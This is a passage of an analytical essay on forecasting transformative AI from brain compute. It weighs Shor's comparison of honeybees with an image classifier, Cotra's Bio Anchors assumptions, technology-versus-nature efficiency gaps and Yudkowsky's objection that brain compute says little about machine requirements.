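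This changes how much weight the bee result should get in a forecast, because forecasters need the machine's requirement rather than the ratio. Suppose that the error of 2 in the middle case has two independent parts, one with a standard deviation of 1 from the shared costs of neurons and synapses, and one with a standard deviation of 1.73 from everything else. (Independent errors combine by their squares, and 1² + 1.73² = 2².) Before the measurement, uncertainty in both the ratio and the brain estimate gave the requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s a variance of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The figure that Shor derived from the bee excludes the shared error, so its error variance is only 3. The weight is 3.25 ÷ (3.25 + 3), or 0.52, instead of 0.36.

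Uncertainty about the compute needed to match a neuron therefore increases the influence of the bee comparison, because it makes the old estimate less reliable but not the new one. In this example, the requirement falls by 2.1 orders of magnitude, to about 10¹³·⁹ FLOP/s. A lower ratio accounts for 1.4 orders of that fall, and a lower estimate for the brain accounts for 0.6. The brain estimate falls because Carlsmith's method may overstate the compute needed for every neuron, which would help explain why the bee looked so inefficient.

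All of this assumes that imitating a bee neuron takes as much computation as imitating a human one. Shor, who has no background in neuroscience, made this assumption because the basic anatomy looked similar to her, and wrote that she was very uncertain whether it was reasonable. A reader of her post mentioned research in which it took a network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one large neuron from the cortex. If human neurons are that complicated and bee neurons are simpler, the human brain is equivalent to more than 100,000 bee brains in computation, and the estimate of what a machine needs rises in proportion. If bee synapses fire faster than human ones, the estimate falls.

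Several other errors do not cancel either:

- **The size of the two brains.** Counting human synapses at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ changes the answer by up to a factor of ten.
- **The share of the bee's brain that does the task.** Shor counted a third of the neurons. She noted that this third may have more synapses per neuron than the rest of the brain, which would make her figure too low, but most of it may have been busy with something else.
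- **The time for a choice.** Shor assumed five seconds, and one or fifteen would be hard to rule out.
- **The unmodelled differences**, such as the bee's wider range of abilities and the mismatch between the two tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that the errors from brain size and time each have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the difference between bee and human neurons 0.5, and the share of the brain 0.8. Together these give a standard deviation of only about 1.0. For the total to reach the 1.73 used above, the unmodelled differences would need a standard deviation of 1.4 orders, a factor of 25, and would account for nearly two thirds of the variance. Learning more about what the bee's brain does during those five seconds would therefore improve the inference, while learning more about how much computation a synapse performs would hardly help.

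### Why repeating the comparison has limited value

One bee and one program make a small sample. Comparing more animals with more machines would help with errors that differ between comparisons. If the estimated time for a choice is too long in one study and too short in another, the errors tend to average out. But an error common to all the studies stays in the average, however many studies there are.

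The average of *n* comparisons has an error variance equal to the shared variance plus 1/*n* of the random variance. The table uses the middle case, an error variance of 4, and compares fully independent errors with errors that are half shared.

| Number of comparisons | Update weight, all errors independent | Update weight, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
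| 10 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

If half of the variance is common to all the comparisons, going from ten comparisons to a hundred adds almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries the same information as some smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that, for experts who are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other, the gain over a single expert can never exceed one divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the last column, any number of comparisons is worth at most two independent ones.

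Comparisons of brains with machines probably share a large error. A LessWrong post, *estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition*, compared the human visual cortex with image classifiers and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave a lower figure than Cotra's. After collecting most of the data, the writer realised that the visual cortex does much more than recognise still pictures. Shor's comparison has the same problem with the mushroom bodies. The agreement between the two results is weak support for either, because a specialised machine will look efficient beside any brain that also does other work. Replacing the bee with a mouse would average out mistakes about bee neurons but would not reduce this shared error.

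The experts Carlsmith interviewed may share an error as well. He warned that the way he found them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Interviewing more people found the same way would have made the average more stable but not more accurate.

A second method is more useful when it can go wrong for different reasons than the first. Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation by counting the arithmetic for neurons and synapses, and also by scaling up from machines that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina. A third method derives an upper limit from the energy the brain consumes, using Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limit does not depend on how anyone models a synapse, so it checks the first method in a way that another count of synapses could not. Carlsmith did not consider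 the energy argument conclusive, but he thought the true figure was unlikely to exceed the limit.

A prior and the evidence used to update it can also be dependent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents that rely on the same evidence, describes how an estimate passed around a network can return to its source as part of someone else's estimate. If the recipient treats it as new, she counts the same observations twice and becomes overconfident. Cotra's estimate already rested partly on a comparison of bees with vision models, which Shor's figure replaces. Anyone who adds Shor's result to Cotra's forecast should therefore first remove that comparison from the prior. Doing so widens the prior and slightly increases the weight on Shor's result, but the correction is probably small because Cotra had several other reasons for her estimate.

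### Did the result validate the method?

Shor concluded that her result somewhat validates biological anchors. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals, so her conclusion depends on how likely her result would have been if a rival hypothesis were true.

One hypothesis is that brains and machines are comparable, meaning that the measured log ratio should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which allows for both measurement error and real differences. The rival hypothesis is ignorance, under which the log ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to +10. A measured log ratio of −3 has a probability density of 0.065 under the first hypothesis and 0.05 under the second, so it favours comparability by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should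 now put the probability of comparability at 56%.

Even the most favourable width for the first hypothesis, a standard deviation of 3, raises the odds only to 1.6 to 1, which is too low to support the claim. Choosing a different rival hypothesis changes the odds more. The table keeps the standard deviation at 2 and adds the recounted result.

| Rival hypothesis about the log ratio | Shor's result, −3 | Recounted result, −1.6 |
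|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −10 to +10 | 1.3 to 1 for comparability | 2.9 to 1 for |
| Anywhere from −5 to +5 | 1.5 to 1 against | 1.4 to 1 for |
| Machines need about 1,000 times more (mean +3, standard deviation 2) | 29 to 1 for | 10 to 1 for |
| Machines need about 1,000 times less (mean −3, standard deviation 2) | 3.1 to 1 against | 1.1 to 1 against |

The original result clearly counts against only one rival hypothesis, that machines are far less efficient than brains. This has some value as evidence because both Shor and Cotra had leaned towards expecting brains to be more efficient. But it gives a sceptic who doubts that brains are a useful guide at all little reason to reconsider.

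Shor was right that the test could have counted against comparability. Compared with the rival hypothesis that spreads its probability from −10 to +10, a log ratio of −6 would have been evidence against comparability by 23 to 1. But even a perfect match, a log ratio of 0, would have favoured comparability by only 4 to 1. The original result was close to neutral. It would have favoured neither hypothesis if the program had used 2,100 times less computation than the bee, instead of 1,000 times less.

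The recounted figure gives stronger, though still modest, support for the narrow claim that one insect and one program use similar amounts of computation for one kind of task. Drawing a useful forecast from that similarity requires a separate argument.

### Carrying the whole distribution through

A forecast multiplies the compute ratio by several other uncertain quantities, and multiplying the best guess for each can give a badly misleading answer. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life should have arisen many times, yet astronomers see no sign of it. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears and how long a civilisation remains detectable.

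"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a simplified example in which the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

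Then they drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the nine together and repeated this many times. The galaxy came out empty in 21% of cases. The average number of inhabited stars was still 100, but a few draws with unusually high products accounted for much of it. In other draws, several factors were small at once and the product fell far below one in a billion. The calculation used no new facts about the galaxy, but using only the best guesses had left out the possibility that the product is tiny.

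Sandberg and colleagues used realistic ranges in the Drake equation and found a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, for which they consider a range of 200 orders of magnitude defensible.

Brain compute is far less uncertain than that, but the mean and median still differ enough to change the answer. In the middle case of the worked example, the median ratio after the update is 0.36, so the machine needs about a third as much computation as the brain. The mean of the same distribution is 16. Someone who summarizes this distribution with a single number could therefore conclude that the machine needs less computation than the brain or much more, depending on which number they use. GiveWell's derivation contains a small mistake of this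 kind, describing its multiplicative error as having a mean of one when one is the median. For an error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the mean is about 40,000.

Another problem is that multiplying the ends of ranges overstates the uncertainty. To work out how many parameters, or adjustable values, a transformative model would have, Cotra estimated that such a model performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and runs 0.1 to 10 times a second. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, a range of four orders of magnitude. If the two quantities are independent and each range has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the 95% range for their product spans only 2.8 orders, because both are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

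Cotra then simplified further by using a single ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Using a best guess here does little harm, because if the computation the model uses each second has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, including the uncertainty in the ratio would raise the standard deviation of the parameter count only to about 1.7. It matters more that her calculation links computation per second to the parameter count, so that a high value for the first brings a high value for the second. Training compute depends on both, so drawing them independently would make its range too narrow.

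Sandberg and colleagues also worked out how evidence about a product should change the estimates of its factors. Seeing no aliens should lower our estimates of all the factors, but mostly the ones we knew least about. Depending on the type of evidence, their median for the fraction of planets that develop life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, and their median for how long civilisations last falls by a factor of two at most. The bee result works the same way, on a much smaller scale. In the earlier example, the ratio accounted for 1.4 orders of magnitude of the fall and the brain estimate for 0.6, because the ratio was more uncertain.

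Their treatment of unreliable observations also applies to the bee comparison. If each search for aliens can fail for its own reasons, enough searches will overcome the problem. But every search may fail for the same reason, for example because our methods can't detect civilisations. The correct posterior is then a blend of the prior and the posterior from taking the observations at face value.

A forecaster can treat the bee comparison the same way. Suppose that, after seeing the result, she thinks there is a 48% chance that it has no bearing on transformative models, and otherwise trusts it to within one order of magnitude. Her blended mean is −0.4, the same as in the middle case of the worked example, but the distribution has a different shape. The blend gives a chance of about 21% that the machine needs at least 100 times less computation than a brain, compared with 10% under the single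 bell curve. The low end of the distribution matters much more than its middle for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether transformative AI might arrive within 10 to 20 years.

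## Differences the calculation leaves out and how analysts allow for them

In the worked case, unmodelled differences accounted for nearly two thirds of the error that did not cancel. That calculation treated them as equally likely to raise or lower the result. Several probably shift it in a known direction, and a forecaster can try to correct for those.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to sort such differences in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Her best-known example was the physicists' comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared properties the positive analogy. Known differences, such as billiard balls having colours when molecules do not, form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to be shared or different, and these make a model useful for prediction.

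In the bee case, the positive analogy is that the bee and the program both sort small, blurry pictures into categories after very few examples, with fairly similar scores. The negative analogy includes everything else a bee can do, and the tens of thousands of practice tasks the program needed. We do not yet know how much of its brain a bee uses for a choice, how much of its ability comes from evolution, or whether it always tries to choose correctly, so these belong to the neutral analogy. Shor wanted to predict whether a compute ratio found on this task holds for the work of a human brain, and that is also neutral.

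Analysts can ignore a known difference if it has no effect on the prediction. Physicists can ignore the colour of billiard balls, for example, because colour does not change how they bounce. A bee's other abilities do matter, because they use the same neurons, and the estimate counts those neurons' computation as part of the picture task.

### Which way each difference pushes

Shor raised most of the differences herself. Others came from readers of her post, among them Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it for his Alignment Newsletter. The table shows how each affects the program's apparent advantage, which was 1,000 in Shor's calculation and about 40 after the recount of the program's operations.

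| Difference | Effect on the program's apparent advantage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain that works on the choice | Overstates it | A factor of 10 to 300, if Carlsmith's percentages for the visual cortex apply |
| Breadth of behaviour | Overstates it | About 50, in Shah's guess for all his reasons together |
| The bee's motivation | Overstates it | No estimate |
| Number of examples needed | Overstates it, if learning counts | No estimate in computation |
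| Training compute | Depends on what counts as a bee's training | See below |
| Inherited knowledge | Understates it | No estimate |
| Rewards during the test | Understates it | Probably small |

Shor thought the comparison was most unfair to bees in ignoring the breadth of what they can do, and she did not know how to allow for this. Shah pointed out that a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the program needs only the features that help it to classify. He expected the bee to be more general even at classification, and to recognise stylised pictures that the program could not. Another commenter remembered that bees were surprisingly bad at abstract shapes, but Shor replied that they had done well with them in the experiments she had read about. A network that could handle drawings as well as photographs would probably have to be larger, which would reduce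 its advantage.

The corrections for breadth and for the share of the brain a task uses overlap, so a forecaster should not apply both in full. Only a small part of a bee's mushroom bodies may work on the choice because the rest is doing other things. Breadth can also increase the number of neurons the task needs, since neurons that serve several purposes may be less efficient at each. One reader thought that evolution would have found a way to sort pictures with far fewer neurons if a bee had needed no other skill to survive.

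Motivation affects the bees' score. Shah suggested that a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but land on it only 60% of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else. This would explain why the bees did no better when one of the pictures was identical to the sample, but so would Shor's suggestion that they could not see the pictures clearly. Moving the pictures closer would help to test this, since it should raise the score only if the bees had trouble seeing them.

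The bees' accuracy score does not appear in the division, but it determines which program is a fair match. If bees classify with 90% accuracy, Shor should have compared them with the best programs on her list, which may need more computation than the one she chose. If the figure is 60%, she should have used a weaker program. By March 2021, a few months after her analysis, the list included programs with scores closer to the bees', but she did not redo the calculation.

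The bees also learned from far fewer examples than the program, which had 60,000 practice tasks. The ratio leaves out the computation used for that practice. Shor guessed that the bees' 80 or so rewarded visits mainly taught them what the maze required, rather than what the categories looked like. In the experiment with human faces, bees performed reasonably well after about 30 choices.

Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct choices during the category test too, because bees that found no sugar might have stopped coming. Each bee made about 28 visits in that test, so some of the 60% could come from practice with the test pictures. The researchers limited this by allowing only two visits at a time and returning to the original training in between.

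Evolution may also have prepared the bees to recognise flowers, which would have helped them. Shor found little sign of this. The bees were no more accurate with flowers than with the other pictures, and she thought the photographs showed flowers from angles a bee would rarely see.

Training compute is harder to compare because the result depends on how much of the bee's past is counted. A commenter on Shor's post objected that most of a program's computation goes into training and expected a full count to bring the program closer to the bee. Suppose that each practice task used 100 pictures, and that adjusting the network takes three times as much computation as running it. At the recounted 5 × 10⁸ FLOP per picture, the training would have taken about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A bee's brain at 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would use about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP in 80 visits of 30 seconds, so the program would have used about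 300 times as much. But a bee has already learned a lot before it enters the maze. Over a summer worker's life of about six weeks, its brain would use about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, five times as much as the program's training. Counting the evolution of insects would add vastly more to the bee's total.

### Leaving the centre or moving it

Shor kept 1,000 as her central figure. She wrote that the comparison put bees at a disadvantage in several ways, but she did not think it was obvious which way to adjust the estimate for a transformative model. She allowed for the differences by advising a smaller change in the forecast date.

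Those two statements are compatible, because the adjustment also depends on the human brain. Call a brain's excess the factor by which its computation exceeds what it would need if it did only the work in question. The estimate then becomes:

machine's requirement = human brain compute × compute ratio × (bee's excess ÷ human's excess)

A bee's excess is large if most of its brain has nothing to do with sorting pictures. A human brain has an excess too, since a transformative model may not need to walk, digest or recognise relatives. If the two excesses are equal, they cancel and the bee ratio needs no correction. Analysts who leave the central estimate unchanged are therefore assuming that the two are equal, or at least that neither is more likely to be larger.

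Shah did not think the bee's excess and the human's were equal. He expected transformative work to require a fairly broad understanding of the world, so a machine doing it would have less to leave out than an image classifier does. He estimated that this changes the answer by a factor of about 50, though he called the figure a wild guess. A transformative model would then need 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 20 times less computation than a human brain instead of 1,000 times less. The factor of 50 could mean an excess of 100 for the bee and 2 for the human, or 300 and 6, but Shah gave no such breakdown.

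His reasons don't depend on how many operations the program performs, so his correction and the recount should be multiplied together. If the ratio is 40 instead of 1,000, a correction by a factor of 50 means the machine needs about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than the brain. That is still only an eighth of Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model, but only because she multiplied her figure for the brain by ten.

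Shah thought that the corrected ratio would bring the forecast to about 2045, the same year that Shor recommended. Shor had taken a result that implied 2035 and moved the forecast a third of the way toward it. Shah instead changed the result so that it implied 2045, and said that he had not yet allowed for the study's uncertainty. If he had also moved the forecast only a third of the way, he would have ended at about 2048.

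### Why a bias needs its own correction

A cook weighs flour and forgets to subtract the weight of the bowl. The scale reads 800 grams and the bowl weighs 300, so she has 500 grams of flour. If she expected about 400 grams and, distrusting the scale, averages that with the reading, she gets 600, which is closer to the true weight than 800 was. If she had expected 900 grams, averaging would have given 850, which is further away. Discounting a reading moves it towards what the person already believed, while subtracting the bowl's weight removes the error.

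The same happens with the bee. In the middle case of the earlier worked example, the forecaster starts from a log ratio of +1, gives Shor's −3 a weight of 0.36 and ends at −0.4. If she first applies Shah's factor of 50, the measurement becomes −1.3 and she ends at +0.2. Correcting for the bias and trusting the study less are easy to confuse here because both make her change her estimate less. They have opposite effects for someone who had expected machines to need 10,000 times less computation than brains, a log ratio of −4. At the same weight of 0.36, the uncorrected result moves this person to −3.6. A lower weight would keep them closer to −4, while correcting the result first would move them to −3.0.

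A forecaster who makes the correction should reduce the error she allows for, or she will count the same doubt twice. In the earlier illustration, the unmodelled differences had a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. If Shah's guess is right to within about a factor of five, or 0.7 orders, the total error variance falls from 4 to about 2.5. The weight rises from 0.36 to 0.47, and the forecaster ends at −0.1. The correction therefore makes the result less extreme but increases its influence.

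### Worst cases and better matches

Some analysts check whether the conclusion still holds under the least favourable assumptions instead of estimating a correction. Shor's conclusion does not hold, because with all three of Carlsmith's values at their lowest and only 0.3% of the mushroom bodies involved in the choice, the program needs about 20 times more computation than the bee.

A failure in the worst case is hard to interpret because the worst case combines several unlikely values. If each of the four uncertain inputs independently had a 10% chance of being that low, the chance of all four being that low would be 1 in 10,000. Almost any rough estimate would fail such a test, so failing it is little evidence against this one.

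Calculating how large a single difference would have to be to cancel the result is more useful. With Shor's original ratio of 1,000, the program needs less computation than the bee as long as more than 0.1% of the mushroom bodies' computation goes into the choice. With the recounted ratio of 40, the threshold is 2.5%, and it rises to about 12% if the program has to process five pictures for each choice, as a bee must. Carlsmith's range for the visual cortex was 0.3% to 10%, so Shor's result held throughout that range if her count of the program's operations was right. With the recount, the result depends on what share of the mushroom bodies' computation goes into the choice, which no one has measured.

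The remaining option is to choose a task for which the comparison needs less correction. Shor partly did this by using few-shot classification. Carlsmith had compared the visual cortex with classifiers that recognise only a fixed set of labels, whereas Shor's had to learn new categories on the spot, which is closer to what a brain does. She thought it would be interesting to compare bees with CLIP and Image GPT, two more general image models, but did not attempt it.

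A commenter on her post suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining many machine-learning programs, for example in a drone. The comparison could then use the bee's whole brain, without guessing what share of it does the task. A rough calculation suggests that the machine might not need less computation than the bee's brain. Running Lee's network on ten pictures a second would take 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, more than a third of the central estimate for the entire bee brain, and the drone would still have to fly, navigate, smell and find its way home. Engineers would no doubt choose a network that needs less computation for a drone. The commenter admitted that this is a much more complicated question than the one Shor asked.

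### Comparing other technologies with nature

These corrections all come from examining the bee and the program more closely. Bio Anchors also used less direct evidence, which was how well human technology performs compared with nature at other tasks. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, described this part of Cotra's reasoning in a comment that Scott Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). According to him, she put machine learning about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one, so a machine would need about 300 times as much computation as the brain, or somewhere between 30 and 3,000 times. Her forecast used a smaller net figure of one order of magnitude.

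The estimate assumes that, at any given time, the gap between human designs and natural ones is about the same in every field. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), who broadly defends Bio Anchors, called this assumption the part that worried them most. They described the evidence for it as small, fragile and contained in an eight-page document.

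The comparisons are deliberately rough. A dialysis machine draws two to three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. A person's kidneys make up about half a percent of the body, so their proportional share of its 80 watts is about half a watt, which makes the machine two to three orders of magnitude less efficient. An artificial heart is one or two orders of magnitude less efficient than a real one. A V100, a graphics chip from 2017, delivers about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for 300 watts, and a brain perhaps 10¹⁵ for 20 watts, so the brain does about 300 times more computation per watt. Allowing for the chip's higher precision and faster communication reduces the gap to one or two orders of magnitude.

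Whether solar panels outperform plants depends on the measure. Panels turn sunlight into usable energy more efficiently than leaves do, by up to an order of magnitude. But the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, while a solar installation takes about 4,000 days to produce energy worth what it cost to build, which makes human technology four orders of magnitude worse on that measure. Nine such figures for organs, panels, chips, cameras and motors average 2.3 orders of magnitude in nature's favour, close to Cotra's estimate. However, their standard deviation is about 1.6 orders, so "give or take one" understates their spread.

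The commenter on Yudkowsky's post also sketched a theory that would make the claim less strange. Evolution and human engineers both search for good designs, and both may be very far from the best possible one. If so, how well each does might depend mainly on how many of the possible designs it has searched, and hardly at all on the field. The gap between them would then reflect how much better one has searched than the other. The commenter wanted someone to work out this theory, state which measures it covers, and repeat the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000.

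### What flight shows about a constant gap

Flight allows a version of that historical check. In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with nine flying machines. It measured the distance each flew per unit of energy, then multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass to credit heavy aircraft for carrying more. Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *flights of wonder* that evolution mostly won. She noted that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry.

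The machines range from the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to a modern airliner, so the study's average figures give the gap at several dates.

| Aircraft | First flight | Advantage of the wandering albatross, counting mass | Advantage of the monarch butterfly, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 52 | 3 million |
| Vickers Vimy | 1917 | 13 | 9 million |
| P-51 Mustang | 1940 | 6 | 4 million |
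| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 4 | 170 million |

If mass is counted, the gap shrank by more than an order of magnitude, mostly in the first 40 years. If only distance is counted, it grew by a factor of about 60, because aircraft became much heavier. Neither result fits a theory in which the gap stays constant. Either could fit a theory in which all gaps change together, but only if other technologies followed the same course as aircraft.

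In 2020, the best animal scored two to eight times better than the best machine when mass was counted. That result reversed in 2022, when AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a very light solar-powered unmanned aircraft that scored about 50 times better than the albatross. On distance alone, the butterfly still led, but its lead over the best machine fell from a factor of at least 3,000 to about 200.

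The Zephyr's score must leave out most of the energy the aircraft uses. An aircraft in level flight must spend at least as much energy as its drag multiplied by the distance it flies. The Zephyr's score implies that its weight is about 1,100 times its drag, while the best sailplanes reach about 70. AI Impacts notes that its scores leave out the energy flyers gain from sunlight and air currents. This omission also raises the albatross's score, since the bird gets much of its energy from the wind. The gaps between scores depend heavily on how the analyst counts energy, and AI Impacts considered the results weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve.

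### Schneider-Joseph's objection

Even a reliable average gap between technology and nature might not be evidence about machine learning in 2020. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of Cotra's cases had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms at the time. Someone using the same cases to judge the algorithms of 20 years earlier or later would have reached a very similar figure.

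Cotra's other assumptions make this a serious problem. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, a gain of two to three orders of magnitude in 20 years. If algorithms also improved at that rate before 2020, and were 2.5 orders behind the brain in that year, they were about five orders behind in 2000 and would match it around 2040. Comparing kidneys with dialysis machines would have given a gap of roughly 2.5 orders at all three dates, so the estimate could have been right for only one of them.

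His point about timing does not hold in every case. In 2000 a cheap processor delivered about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s for 20 watts, nearly four orders of magnitude less per watt than the V100. Solar panels cost about 100 times more when they first became practical in the 1960s than they do now. But these exceptions do not help Cotra's estimate. A chip's FLOP per watt does not affect how many FLOP an algorithm needs. Bio Anchors also forecasts the price of computation separately, so the calculation already accounts for improvements in chips.

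A defender of the estimate could say that it describes a stage of development rather than a year. On this reading, people's first working version of something nature does is typically two or three orders of magnitude worse than nature's, whether they build it in 1960 or 2040, which would explain why the figure stays the same over time. The figure would then apply to the first transformative model, whenever someone builds it. Cotra instead applied it to the algorithms of 2020 and reduced the requirement each year as algorithms improved. On the defender's reading, those reductions count the same progress twice, and removing them would make her forecast later.

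Alexander found the objection interesting enough to ask, in *Open Thread 422*, whether everyone had missed it. The commenter on Yudkowsky's post had nearly raised it a few months earlier by proposing to repeat the comparison for 1950 and 2000. Doing so would test whether the gap is the same across fields at each date. Even if it were, Schneider-Joseph's objection would stand unless machine learning was one of the fields.

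Commenters on that post also debated how far such a weak argument should move anyone. The defender of Bio Anchors said that someone with no settled view can reasonably update a lot on an error-prone argument if it has some connection to reality, and that such reasoning had roughly worked in a few cases where the answer was known. Another commenter replied that there would be plenty of crazy arguments for any given date, whatever the true date was, so encountering one is hardly evidence. Schneider-Joseph's objection is a more precise version of this point. If the kidney comparison would have given 2.5 whether algorithms were one order of magnitude behind the brain or five, that result is equally probable under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it should not shift a forecaster's belief between them, however vague the prior.

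To pass his test, evidence has to change when algorithms change and should not change when only the chips do. The bee comparison passes. By 2023, a program that beat Lee's on the same benchmark needed only about a twentieth of the computation, so repeating Shor's calculation with the newer program would have shown an advantage over the bee about 20 times larger. A comparison between one insect and one classifier has faults, but it is better evidence about the algorithms of its time than a dialysis machine is.

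A series of such comparisons would be better still. Researchers could choose an animal, a task and a score, then record the least computation a program needed to reach that score in each year. This would show how large the gap was in 2020 and whether it was closing at the same rate on different tasks. The rate may differ between tasks. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports later research showing that the apparent rate of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones. The series would therefore have to include tasks much harder than telling a flower from a landscape, which probably means using animals with larger brains than a bee's.

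## Whether the brain's compute says anything about a machine's

Comparing more animals with more programs would help a forecaster only if the computation in a brain bears on what a machine will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it has almost no bearing. If he is right, even a perfect figure for the brain would hardly change the forecast, so there is little point in counting a program's operations again or working out what share of a bee's brain makes a choice.

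Yudkowsky wrote his argument as imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. The objections are therefore his own versions of what they might say, though some are strong.

### What the date depends on

In Yudkowsky's account, three things determine when general AI arrives:

1. **The computation developers can afford.** It has grown steadily, and anyone can plot it.
2. **What people know about building a mind.** This grows too, but nobody has a good way to measure it.
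3. **How much computation it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge.** About this we know almost nothing.

General AI arrives when developers can afford as much computation as they need. The amount they need falls as they learn more, but we cannot plot that decline without knowing how fast knowledge grows and how much computation each advance saves. A brain provides only one measurement, the amount of computation that evolution's design uses. Yudkowsky compares forecasters who rely on it to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He also jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew that rate was exactly right, we could not predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

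In computer chess, the computation required can depend heavily on knowledge. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported tests suggesting that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. But the algorithms of 1995 could not reach the standard of 2015 with any amount of computation. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computation improves it, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Programmers in 1995 could not have learned how far their algorithms could go by counting a grandmaster's neurons.

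Carl Shulman, who also commented, defended the focus on computation. He thought that computation probably explained more of the progress in AI than human labour did, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant amount of labour still produces a stream of new algorithms. Even if Shulman is right, his argument only supports tracking computation. It does not show how much computation general intelligence requires, which is what the brain estimate is for.

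### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky argues that forecasting AI from the brain's computation has the same form as forecasting it from the brain's power consumption, so if one inference is valid, the other should be too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that general AI will also need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply that much power to a computer. Computers have drawn far more than that since the first electronic machines.

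He thinks the energy version looks absurd only because we know how brains and chips use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across membranes, and chips use it to switch transistors. We don't know how a brain uses computation, or how the first general AI will, and our ignorance of both is no reason to expect them to match. He predicts that anyone who learned the details would find the two so different that the comparison was useless, so he says we should discount it now. That prediction needs evidence, but if it is right, his conclusion follows, because anyone who can foresee which way new facts will change their opinion should change it now.

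The energy a machine uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes, so comparing brains and machines by energy includes all the differences in a comparison of computation and adds the difference between neurons and transistors. Energy per operation fell by nearly four orders of magnitude between the cheap processors of 2000 and the V100 of 2017, but a program would give the same answer on either.

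The computation needed for a task also changes over time. If better algorithms halve it every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, it fell by 1.7 to 2.6 orders of magnitude over the same 17 years. Computation is therefore a steadier measure than energy, but not a constant one, so Yudkowsky's argument still partly applies.

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Karnofsky would take an energy comparison seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and was just approaching the brain's power use as it began to succeed at vision and speech. He would need to have no better measure available, and he thinks computation is better. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency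 in using power, which depends on hardware.

Testing his condition about insects requires the kind of evidence that Shor collected. After the recount, the program used about 40 times less computation than the bee, which is roughly what he would expect, but the comparison covers only one visual task. In the conversation set in 1988, Yudkowsky tells Moravec that if engineers could use computation about as well as evolution does, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

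### Restating the dispute as a correlation

The disagreement is about the correlation *r* between the logarithm of brain compute and the logarithm of the compute a machine will need. A correlation of 1 means that either quantity can be calculated exactly from the other, and 0 means that the two logarithms have no linear relationship. Because there is only one first transformative machine, *r* describes how a forecaster's uncertainties about the two quantities are linked, not a pattern across many machines. We could roughly estimate her *r* by asking how far she would raise her estimate for the machine if neuroscientists discovered that the brain did 100 times more computation than she had thought.

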